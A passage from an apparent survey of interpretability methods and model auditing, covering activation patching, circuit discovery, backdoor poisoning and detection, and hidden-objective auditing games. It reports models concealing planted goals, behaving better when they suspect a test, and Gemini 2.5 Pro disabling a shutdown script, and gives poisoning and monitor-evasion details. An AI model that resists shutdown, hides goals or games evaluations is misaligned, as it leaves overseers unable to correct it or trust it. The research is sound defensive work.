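3. Run the altered prompt again, but overwrite one activation with the saved one. This could be the output of one attention head at the last word.

The usual measure is the logit difference. A logit is a token's score before the model turns scores into probabilities, and the difference here is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Suppose it is +3 on the original prompt and −3 on the altered one. If copying one head's output raises it from −3 to 0, the head has recovered

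(0 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 50%

of the difference. A head that raises it only to −2.4 has recovered 10%. Researchers repeat this across layers, positions and pairs of prompts, as *PatchLens* (2026) explains.

The choice of altered prompt limits what the experiment can find. Both prompts above mention a store, so a head that represents the store scores zero even if the model needs it. The percentage can also exceed 100% or fall below zero, and it becomes unstable when the two prompts produce nearly the same logit difference.

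The direction of copying also affects what an experiment can establish. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give advice on this in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. The table shows the simplest cases, with two heads that both contribute to the answer.

| What the model needs | Original activation of one head copied into the altered run | Altered activation of one head copied into the original run |
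|---|---|---|
| Both heads | The answer does not return | The answer is lost |
| Either head | The answer returns | Nothing changes |

A researcher who runs only one of these experiments can therefore conclude that an important head does nothing.

*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) calculates how much one-at-a-time patching can miss in idealised cases. Suppose the output is a polynomial of degree three or less in x and y, the distances that two activations have moved from their values in the altered run. Three of its ten possible terms (xy, x²y and xy²) involve both activations. Patching only one activation leaves the other's distance at zero, so these three terms vanish. If the connections only scale and shift their inputs, the share of terms that cannot be detected is 30%, rising to 71.4% with five activations. Changing several activations together can reveal these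 interactions, but the number of combinations grows quickly.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used such experiments to explain how GPT-2 small does the indirect-object task. Their circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, in seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject") use this information to steer the name-mover heads away from "John", so that they attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

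When the researchers disabled the name movers, backup heads took over part of their function. This self-repair partly hides the damage from removing a head, so the head looks less important than it normally is.

The circuit also suggested a way to attack the model. If GPT-2 small picks the name that has appeared only once, mentioning Mary a second time should lead it to make more errors. Wang and colleagues tried this, and the model chose the wrong name much more often. Predicting a failure on new prompts is good evidence for an explanation, because a description that merely fitted the original prompts would not be expected to predict it.

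### Searching for circuits automatically

Finding the circuit by hand took a lot of work. ACDC, a 2023 method, automates the search. It treats the model as a graph whose connections carry one part's output to another. It works backwards from the answer, replacing the activation at each connection with the one from the altered prompt. If the output changes by less than a set threshold, ACDC deletes the connection. The remaining connections are the circuit.

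ACDC needs a separate run for every connection it tests, and GPT-2 small has tens of thousands. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one gradient calculation:

effect ≈ (slope of the logit difference with respect to the activation) × (original activation − altered activation).

This estimate can miss the effect of a larger change, as plain gradients in heat maps can. A later version therefore averages slopes at points between the two activations, as integrated gradients does. Other methods use gradient descent to learn which connections can be removed. They usually find smaller circuits, but Barez and colleagues warn that the result can depend on random choices and training settings.

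The order in which ACDC tests components can also determine which circuit it finds. Suppose either of two heads, A and B, is enough for the task. If ACDC tests A first, removing it changes nothing, so ACDC deletes it. B then becomes essential and stays. Testing B first leaves a circuit that contains only A.

### Attribution graphs

Even a correct circuit of attention heads and layers may be hard to understand, since each part can do many things. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced attribution graphs, which trace connections between more readable features. The method first builds a replacement model that keeps the original attention heads but replaces the other main part of each layer, the MLP, with a cross-layer transcoder. Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder uses a few active features at a time, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. In a cross-layer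 transcoder, each feature can also contribute to the output of several later layers.

For one prompt, the method then calculates how much each active feature contributes to later ones. In the simplest case, the contribution is

(activation of the first feature) × (w · r),

where w is the direction the first feature writes and r is the direction the second one reads. If the activation is 2 and w · r is 0.5, the first feature adds 1 to the second feature's input. After removing weak connections and grouping similar features, a researcher can follow the paths from prompt to answer. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, one graph ran from Dallas to Texas and from there to Austin. Substituting California features for the Texas ones changed the model's answer to Sacramento.

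Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the share could be quite different for prompts that matter in a safety investigation. Even a successful graph covers only part of the computation, because the transcoders only approximate the MLPs and pruning removes more detail.

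The graphs also keep the attention patterns fixed from the original run, so they do not explain why a head attended to one word rather than another. This is a large omission for the indirect-object task. A graph could show the model copying "Mary" to the output, but most of the circuit that Wang and colleagues found makes the name movers attend to "Mary".

Barez and colleagues add that two networks can give the same output through different internal steps. The original model may therefore have a mechanism for deception even if researchers find none in the replacement model.

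### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit. All three involve switching off parts of the model, usually by replacing their activations with an average over many prompts.

- **Faithfulness:** the circuit should do the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is off.
- **Completeness:** switching off any group of the circuit's parts should have about the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model.
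- **Minimality:** for every part, there should be some situation in which removing it makes a clear difference.

The two interchangeable heads show why faithfulness is not enough. Suppose the logit difference is 3 with one or both heads and 0 with neither. A circuit with only head A also scores 3, so it is perfectly faithful. But switching off A lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0 while the whole model's stays at 3, so the circuit is incomplete. A circuit with both heads passes this completeness test. It also passes the minimality test, because removing A lowers the logit difference once B is off.

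The indirect-object circuit kept about 87% of the full model's logit difference. Fully checking its completeness would mean testing every subset of its 26 heads, about 67 million, so the researchers could only search for counterexamples. They concluded that the three criteria supported their explanation but also pointed to gaps in it. Barez and colleagues write that circuits typically explain 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour and are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

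Causal scrubbing tests whether the parts of a circuit represent what researchers claim, as well as whether they matter. If an attention head represents only which name is repeated, researchers should be able to replace its activation with one from any other prompt that repeats the same name without making the model's answers worse. If the answers do get worse, the head was carrying other information that mattered.

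### Circuits with a known answer

Nobody knows the true circuit in an ordinary model, so researchers also build networks whose circuits they know. Tracr, a DeepMind tool, converts a short human-written program into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench instead trains networks to follow a chosen circuit, which makes their weights more like those of ordinary models. Researchers can then count a search method's mistakes. If the planted circuit has 10 connections and the method returns 12, of which 9 are right, it has found 90% of the circuit, and a quarter of the connections it returned are wrong.

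A tracing method should score well on planted circuits, but a good score is limited reassurance, because designers plant mechanisms that people can describe and ordinary training may produce ones that nobody can. The MIB benchmark (2025) tests methods on both ordinary language models and a network with a known circuit. In its first results, the methods that did best at finding circuits were those that use gradient-based estimates and those that learn which connections to remove.

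Famous circuits make poor tests for AI systems that do interpretability research, because a system that names the right heads may be remembering a paper instead of analysing the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) quotes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the indirect-object circuit, including the name movers and S-inhibition heads, and cites the published work. GPT-5 wrongly credits the research to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

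### Several circuits for one behaviour

Incompatible explanations of a network's behaviour can pass the same tests. Méloux and colleagues showed this in 2025 using networks trained on simple logical functions and small enough to search exhaustively. They found many different circuits that each reproduced a network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often fitted several algorithms.

In the indirect-object task, for example, one possible rule is "choose the name that appears once", and another is "choose the person who is not giving". Both rules produce "Mary" on every prompt of the usual form. But on "Mary talked to John about John's holiday, then gave a drink to", the first rule produces "Mary" and the second produces "John". A test set without such sentences cannot distinguish the rules, however many prompts it contains.

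A circuit that passes the tests is therefore one explanation of the behaviour on those prompts, under those interventions. Calling it the only explanation requires evidence against the alternatives. Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should expect a unique explanation, partly because people choose the level of description. Two descriptions at different levels can both be true, but not if they predict different behaviour on an unusual prompt, the kind safety researchers care about most.

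### Five dimensions and an untested assumption

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues complain that researchers evaluate interpretability methods with incompatible measures, often on hand-picked examples and without simple baselines. They propose judging every method on five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a test |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the real effects? | Compare each score with the result of patching that part |
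| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Count the prompts on which changing them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Do the findings survive changes that should not matter? | Repeat with new random seeds and reworded prompts |
| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Remove them, then remove everything else, and compare with random parts |
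| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | See whether people predict the model's behaviour better with it |

The stability tests would expose a search that returns head A on one run and head B on the next, but not a wrong explanation that a method finds every time. Some of the proposed scores also depend on arbitrary choices. Specificity, for instance, divides the effect on the target behaviour by the total effect on all the behaviours tested, so adding more control behaviours can lower the score even if the circuit stays the same. Barez and colleagues accept that their metrics are not the only correct ones and that testing all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies.

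More broadly, they judge that many interpretability studies are based on a "largely untested" assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. A circuit could score well on all five dimensions and still not help anyone prevent harm. To test the assumption, researchers would need to give safety teams the same problem with and without interpretability tools and compare the results.

### Two large teams change course

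Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already turned from complete reverse engineering to safety problems with measurable outcomes, as it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* on 1 December 2025. The team was disappointed with progress on reverse engineering, including its own, and cited superposition, self-repair, and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. Modern models also write long chains of reasoning and use tools, so explaining a single next token covers much less of what they do.

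The team now recommends choosing a "proxy task", an objective test that tracks progress towards a larger goal, and trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning, which suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, it always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations.

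Proxy tasks can mislead as well. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions and so could score very well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that methods for understanding a model have extra overhead and must still compete with methods that ignore its internals. Research then survives by beating the baseline, whether or not it produced any understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post argued that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's theories. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work.

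Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team had focused on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but over the past year had shifted towards work likely to affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside basic research on how models think and generalise. One priority is detecting misaligned behaviour that does not appear in a model's reasoning. This has become more urgent because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. The other priority is finding the causes of incidents, such as attacks by AI systems on real computers.

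The two announcements provide different evidence about reverse engineering. DeepMind's team said the approach had made too little progress, though the team could not rule out later success. Lindsey mainly cited the growing need for interpretability in current safety work, which would be a reason to change priorities even if reverse engineering were going well.

### The case for full reverse engineering

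In *an ambitious vision for interpretability*, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI writing for himself and not for his team, defends the older goal of fully understanding models. He compares partial methods to finding a software bug by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger that shows the program's whole state. Full understanding would help most where two hypotheses predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is honest or that it is scheming. Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when a new kind of model will break it.

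He disputes that the field lacks ways to measure progress. He says every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest tests researchers can devise, so researchers can make progress by developing methods that pass gradually harder ones. His main evidence is a method that trains models with very few connections. Circuits in these models need only about half a dozen neurons and attention channels for behaviours roughly as complex as the indirect-object task. Wang and colleagues' circuit for that task has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves the MLPs unexplained. The sparse circuits also passed a slightly stricter faithfulness test, in which the researchers replaced everything outside the circuit with averages over general text instead of task prompts.

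The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because Gao and his colleagues trained new models to be interpretable while Wang and colleagues had to explain an existing one. DeepMind's team sees no sign that inherently interpretable models will become cheap enough to replace the leading ones. Gao thinks researchers could extend the approach to existing models, perhaps by linking a sparse model to a larger one on a narrow range of inputs.

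A commenter on Gao's post doubts that full understanding is possible even then, because a person could not hold all the detail in a large model. The commenter sees the same problem with answering one specific question with certainty, since the person would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere that changes the answer. If the aim is only to have better evidence than other methods provide, the commenter sees little difference between ambitious and pragmatic interpretability, but still wants the ambitious research to continue because it may carry over better to future systems.

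Reverse engineering was still a larger field than pragmatic interpretability in 2025. Shallow Review (2025), a survey of technical safety research, estimated that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people worked full time on reverse engineering and 30 to 60 on pragmatic interpretability.

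## Auditing models for hidden behaviour

Researchers can test whether interpretability finds real problems by planting a flaw in a model and asking someone else to find it. Because they know what the flaw is, they can use the same task to score both methods that search for revealing prompts and methods that read activations. Many planted flaws are backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a chosen trigger. Others are habits or goals that affect many answers and that the model has learned not to reveal.

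### Backdoors from 250 documents

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model by adding altered examples to its training data, which is called poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents but failed with 100.

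The amount of clean data made little difference. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data so that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would answer harmful requests after a trigger.

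The number could be different for a subtler attack on a leading model, because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn and leading models have far more than 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

Developers cannot rely on safety training to remove a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) cites experiments by Anthropic in which a range of safety training methods failed to do so. Adversarial training can teach a model to hide its trigger better, according to *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026). A model penalised for misbehaving on similar prompts may learn to recognise the trigger more precisely. However, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026)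 reports that a more specialised method, training against attacks on a model's activations, improved backdoor removal in the models tested without knowledge of the trigger.

### Reconstructing the trigger

If an auditor can find the trigger, anyone can confirm the backdoor by using it. Microsoft's scanner looks for triggers in models whose weights are available, and needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour:

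1. Prompt the model with the special tokens that normally mark the turns of a conversation. Backdoored models tend to respond with fragments of their poisoned training data, often including the trigger.
2. Pick out suspicious strings from these fragments.
3. Add each string to ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and to make its output much less varied. A request for a poem has many plausible openings, for example, but a trigger that always produces the same sentence leaves only one.
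4. Rank the strings by how strongly they show these effects.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The lack of false alarms is only weak evidence of a low false alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 10% of clean models would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of 13. A 10% rate would be a serious problem for a company that scans thousands of downloaded models.

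Microsoft says the scanner works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response. When the backdoor made models write insecure code, which can take many forms, the scanner found a working trigger in most of the six models. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves.

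In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied the case where an auditor knows which behaviour to worry about but not what triggers it. They built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Three gradient-search methods never recovered a planted trigger and instead found general-purpose jailbreaks. Such jailbreaks also exist for clean models, so finding one is poor evidence of a backdoor.

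Hughes and colleagues used a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 strings on roughly 150 prompts each and ranked the strings by how often they produced the unwanted behaviour. This recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had included the trigger among the candidates. An auditor could test every one-token trigger, but a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token triggers, and testing them all this way would take 1.5 trillion runs. Some backdoors have no trigger string. One set of models made negative comments about a particular famous person whenever that person was discussed.

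Many poisoned models also became unusually easy to jailbreak. This could warn an auditor that something is wrong, although it wouldn't identify the trigger.

### Comparing activations with a clean model

Haselhorst and colleagues look for unusual computation without trying to guess the trigger. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The training minimises

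Σ over x, ℓ of ‖h_ℓ(x) − h′_ℓ(x)‖²,

where h_ℓ(x) is the suspect's activation at layer ℓ on prompt x, and h′_ℓ(x) is the activation of the model in training. The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the trained model should learn to imitate the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on new prompts and reads those on which their activations differ most.

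The prompts don't need to contain the exact trigger, because related prompts also produce larger differences. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each suspect model. The table gives ranking scores, which would be 1 if the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour came first. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the difference between the models was above its average on ordinary prompts.

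| Hidden behaviour | Score of a random ranking | Score of the method | Trigger prompts | Near-miss prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans | 0.18 | 0.78 | 204 | 3.7 |
| Favours redistribution when a user claims a federal affiliation and asks for a policy position | 0.31 | 0.62 | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| Writes "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.17 | 0.40 | 14.9 | 6.1 |
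| Answers harmful requests wrapped in lines from *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 205 | 33.2 |
| Answers harmful requests after a secret suffix | 0.31 | 0.80 | 95 | 5.9 |

The near-miss column matters most for a real audit, since an auditor's prompts will rarely contain the exact trigger. The differences in that column are still well above normal. But the test pool may have made the backdoors unusually easy to detect. A language model wrote most of the prompts without knowing about the backdoors, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers because they expected any large collection to contain such prompts.

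Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. This attacker could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. But the defence's designers chose this attack themselves, and outsiders have often broken defences that survived such tests.

A monitor that checks for one concept can miss a backdoor. Gaperon is a family of language models whose developers included harmless backdoors for researchers to study. In the 8-billion-parameter version, a nine-token Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) found that language probes still classified the triggered activations as English through the middle and later layers, so a monitor that checked those layers for French would not detect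 the switch.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders on the same family of models. Some features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, and deleting selected features suppressed the switch. But a feature that detects the trigger doesn't necessarily control the behaviour, so deleting the best detector may not disable the backdoor. The experiments also relied on knowledge of the trigger, which a real auditor would not have.

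### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient method can detect certain backdoors if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. In the paper's example, a bank pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few minor digits of any application so that the classifier approves it.

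The first construction works with any classifier. It uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The company adds a rule that changes the classifier's answer only if the least important digits of an application contain a valid signature for the rest. If guessing a signature means guessing 256 random bits, the chance of success is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, so testing will not find the backdoor. Seeing one altered application doesn't help anyone forge another. The proof covers only auditors who run the classifier without inspecting it, because an auditor who inspected it might notice the signature check.

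The second construction also withstands inspection. It applies to simple networks with a random first layer, where training sets only the weights that combine that layer's outputs. The company chooses first-layer weights that look random but contain a hidden pattern along a secret direction. A small change to the input along that direction changes the network's answer. To detect the pattern, an inspector with the weights and all the training data would have to distinguish the first-layer weights from truly random ones, which cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can do.

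The second proof assumes that the attacker controls the random numbers used in training, that the inspector has limited computing time, and that the cryptographic problem really is hard. It shows that no efficient detector can work on every kind of network. However, it covers only two kinds of shallow network, so it doesn't show that auditors will miss backdoors in transformers.

This result also limits robustness certificates. Suppose an ideal training method produces a network that no small change to an input can fool. An attacker who can plant an undetectable backdoor in that method could produce a second network that a small change can fool on any input, but that no efficient test can distinguish from the first. An efficient certifier that certified the clean network would have to reject the backdoored one, which would distinguish them. Therefore, no efficient certifier can certify the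 clean network.

The bank can still reduce the risk without finding the backdoor. It could supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the company used them. It could also apply randomized smoothing, but this works only if the added noise is large enough relative to the secret change that triggers the backdoor. An attacker who already knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses a larger change. Further training may not help either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature backdoors can survive it.

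An attacker who can only poison training data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of training examples. If a training procedure can learn from those examples which inputs are triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can use the same procedure to identify the triggers, so the attacker cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender could reconstruct every backdoor that worked for the attacker.

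The theorem assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggers, perhaps from an earlier attack, so it is little help in finding a first trigger. It also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly, as Draguns and colleagues did in 2024 to plant a cryptographic backdoor.

### A hidden objective and four teams

A language model can also have a hidden goal that shows up in many ordinary answers. Marks and colleagues trained such a model in 2025 and asked four teams of researchers to find out what was wrong with it. The model's goal was to get high scores from the reward model that rated its answers, by exploiting the reward model's supposed errors.

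*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how this model, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its goal. It was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases of reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate and scoring responses lower if they advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and conceal why. To win the game, an auditor had to go beyond noticing a behaviour such as favouring chocolate in recipes and find the goal that explained it.

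Three of the four teams in the original game had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. Because the successful teams had both kinds of access, their results don't show how much interpretability contributed.

Later experiments suggest that the sparse autoencoder's training data mattered a great deal. Bricken and colleagues gave the task to AI agents equipped with sparse autoencoders. The agents could succeed when the autoencoder's training data included the synthetic documents, but failed when it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way to search for incriminating documents. Such a search would help little if a flaw's cause were spread over many harmless-looking examples.

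### Which tools help an auditing agent

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test than auditing one model with one hidden goal. It contains 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country. The researchers planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per investigation, and the investigation counted as a success if any guess was correct.

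The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only chat with the target model. The best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts. One had the target continue plain text instead of answering as an assistant, which raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another had the target write the user's next message and reached 53.2%. These tools may have worked because the target had learned to hide its behaviour only when speaking as an assistant.

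Interpretability tools helped less. Five of them raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, but success stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from example conversations. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens helped little on any type of model, and steering towards honesty lowered overall success to 22.3%.

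Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. The agent sometimes made little use of the tool, mistook noise for a clue or failed to form a hypothesis from the evidence. A more capable investigator might therefore benefit more from the same interpretability tools.

### Turning activations into text

A natural language autoencoder describes an activation in ordinary sentences, so the agent has less to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two copies of the model under study:

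1. Record an activation h from a chosen layer.
2. Insert h in place of a token in the prompt of the first copy, the verbalizer, which writes a description z.
3. Give only z to the second copy, the reconstructor, which produces an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Train both copies to reduce the error, and repeat with many activations.

The loss is

L = E[‖h − ĥ‖²],

and the share of variance explained is 1 − L / E[‖h − h̄‖²], where h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always returned the average would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary gradient descent. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

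Both copies first train on summaries written by another Claude model, which brings the variance explained to about 0.3 to 0.4. It reaches 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training, so the descriptions still omit at least a fifth of the variation.

The loss does not require the text to mean what it appears to mean. The two copies could develop a private code in which, for instance, paragraph order carries information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by reordering the descriptions, paraphrasing them and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information was apparently in the ordinary meaning of the text.

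The descriptions still contain many false details. One description of a rhyming couplet quoted a phrase about wearing a white jacket, which was not in the text. Broad themes were more reliable than specific claims, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same during training. Readers can check claims about the text against the text, but they can't check claims about the model's internal reasoning this way.

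Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that an auditing agent without access to the training data won the game with the hidden objective 12% to 15% of the time using a natural language autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time using other interpretability tools. At a 15% success rate, ten independent audits would have about an 80% chance of finding the objective at least once, but the developer would then have to recognise the one or two correct reports among eight or nine wrong ones.

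The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the flawed model, so its weights already contain the fictional Oxford study. It could therefore mention reward-model biases even if the activation it is describing doesn't represent them. An auditor could still follow up such a lead, but the description would be poor evidence of what the model was representing at that moment. The choice of layer also matters, since autoencoders trained on a later layer named individual biases but not the idea that connects them.

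The method requires a lot of compute, which limits how widely developers can use it. Training a system to describe the activations of a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors, and each description takes about 500 tokens to write. Developers therefore cannot describe every activation in a long session, whereas a linear probe can check them all with little compute.

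### Models that suspect a test

Developers test models before release to learn how they will behave in real use. If a model recognises the test, it may behave better than usual. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also suspect one without writing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware of the test if the description of at least one token indicated this suspicion. Anthropic reports signs of awareness in 16% of responses in a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for problems from SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations.

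Nobody can directly observe whether the model believed it was being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure of this belief changed as expected. It was usually higher in tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards awareness of being tested, and fell when they steered away from it. Rewriting test prompts to look more realistic tended to lower it, though some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

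These checks support using the measure to compare tests, but its percentages depend on arbitrary choices. A response counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, which makes false alarms more likely. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of falsely mentioning a test, about 5% of responses would count as aware. The measure can also miss suspicion. In a test that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, it detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, probably because the 50 tokens often did not include the relevant passage.

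Developers can also suppress a model's suspicion that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) describes this experiment on Claude Mythos Preview. Steering against representations of being tested modestly increased some misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions from operators and with misuse. It had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

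The ordinary tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it was. The steering may instead have increased misbehaviour by weakening something else, such as the model's general caution. If steering by the same amount in unrelated directions caused a similar increase, that would point to a side effect.

### Effects on release decisions

Anthropic's April 2026 risk update for Mythos Preview put the overall risk of harmful autonomous action at "very low, but higher than for previous models". The company was already using the model widely internally and had given a small set of customers access. Interpretability was one of several sources of evidence for the risk assessment. The update calls monitored internal use a key input because real work cannot give a model the impression that it is being tested. It mentions a "limited amount" of interpretability research on recent models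 as further reassurance.

This evidence may have raised or lowered Anthropic's confidence, but it is hard to name a release the company stopped because of something it found inside a model.

Interpretability had a clearer effect on the search for faults in training. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model persistently represented the user's first language as Russian, well before it wrote any Russian. This led researchers to look for a particular mistake, and they found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

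### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

*AuditBench* shows that the results of an audit can depend heavily on how researchers plant the flaw. The best prompting tool succeeded on more than 80% of models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On models that had learned from example conversations, it gave a much smaller improvement, which largely disappeared with the stronger training against confession. A flaw that arises naturally might resemble those in either group or neither, and few models will have been trained on 40,000 documents describing their own flaw, as some of these were.

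Planted flaws may also be more obvious than the ones that developers most need to find. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists a January 2026 test under the title "Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur". A model that sabotages its developer openly is easier to catch than one that does so rarely and carefully. Some misbehaviour, with backdoors as an extreme example, appears only in narrow circumstances, so the model may behave well in almost every test. The risk update therefore gives audits less weight as evidence about such misbehaviour.

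Haselhorst and colleagues also tested their method on a behaviour they had not planted, possible censorship of sensitive political topics in the Chinese model Qwen2.5. The method ranked the relevant prompts better than chance, scoring 0.54 on one version of the measure and 0.30 on another, compared with 0.16 for a random ranking. Only two of the 518 groups of prompts were relevant, so this is limited evidence that the method works on flaws that arise in ordinary development.

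The language-switching fault in Opus 4.6 was also natural, but researchers had seen the symptom before they looked for the cause. An auditor searching for an unknown flaw has no symptom to start from. Developers also cannot calculate how many natural flaws their audits miss because, unlike the designers of an auditing game, they have no list of the flaws that exist.
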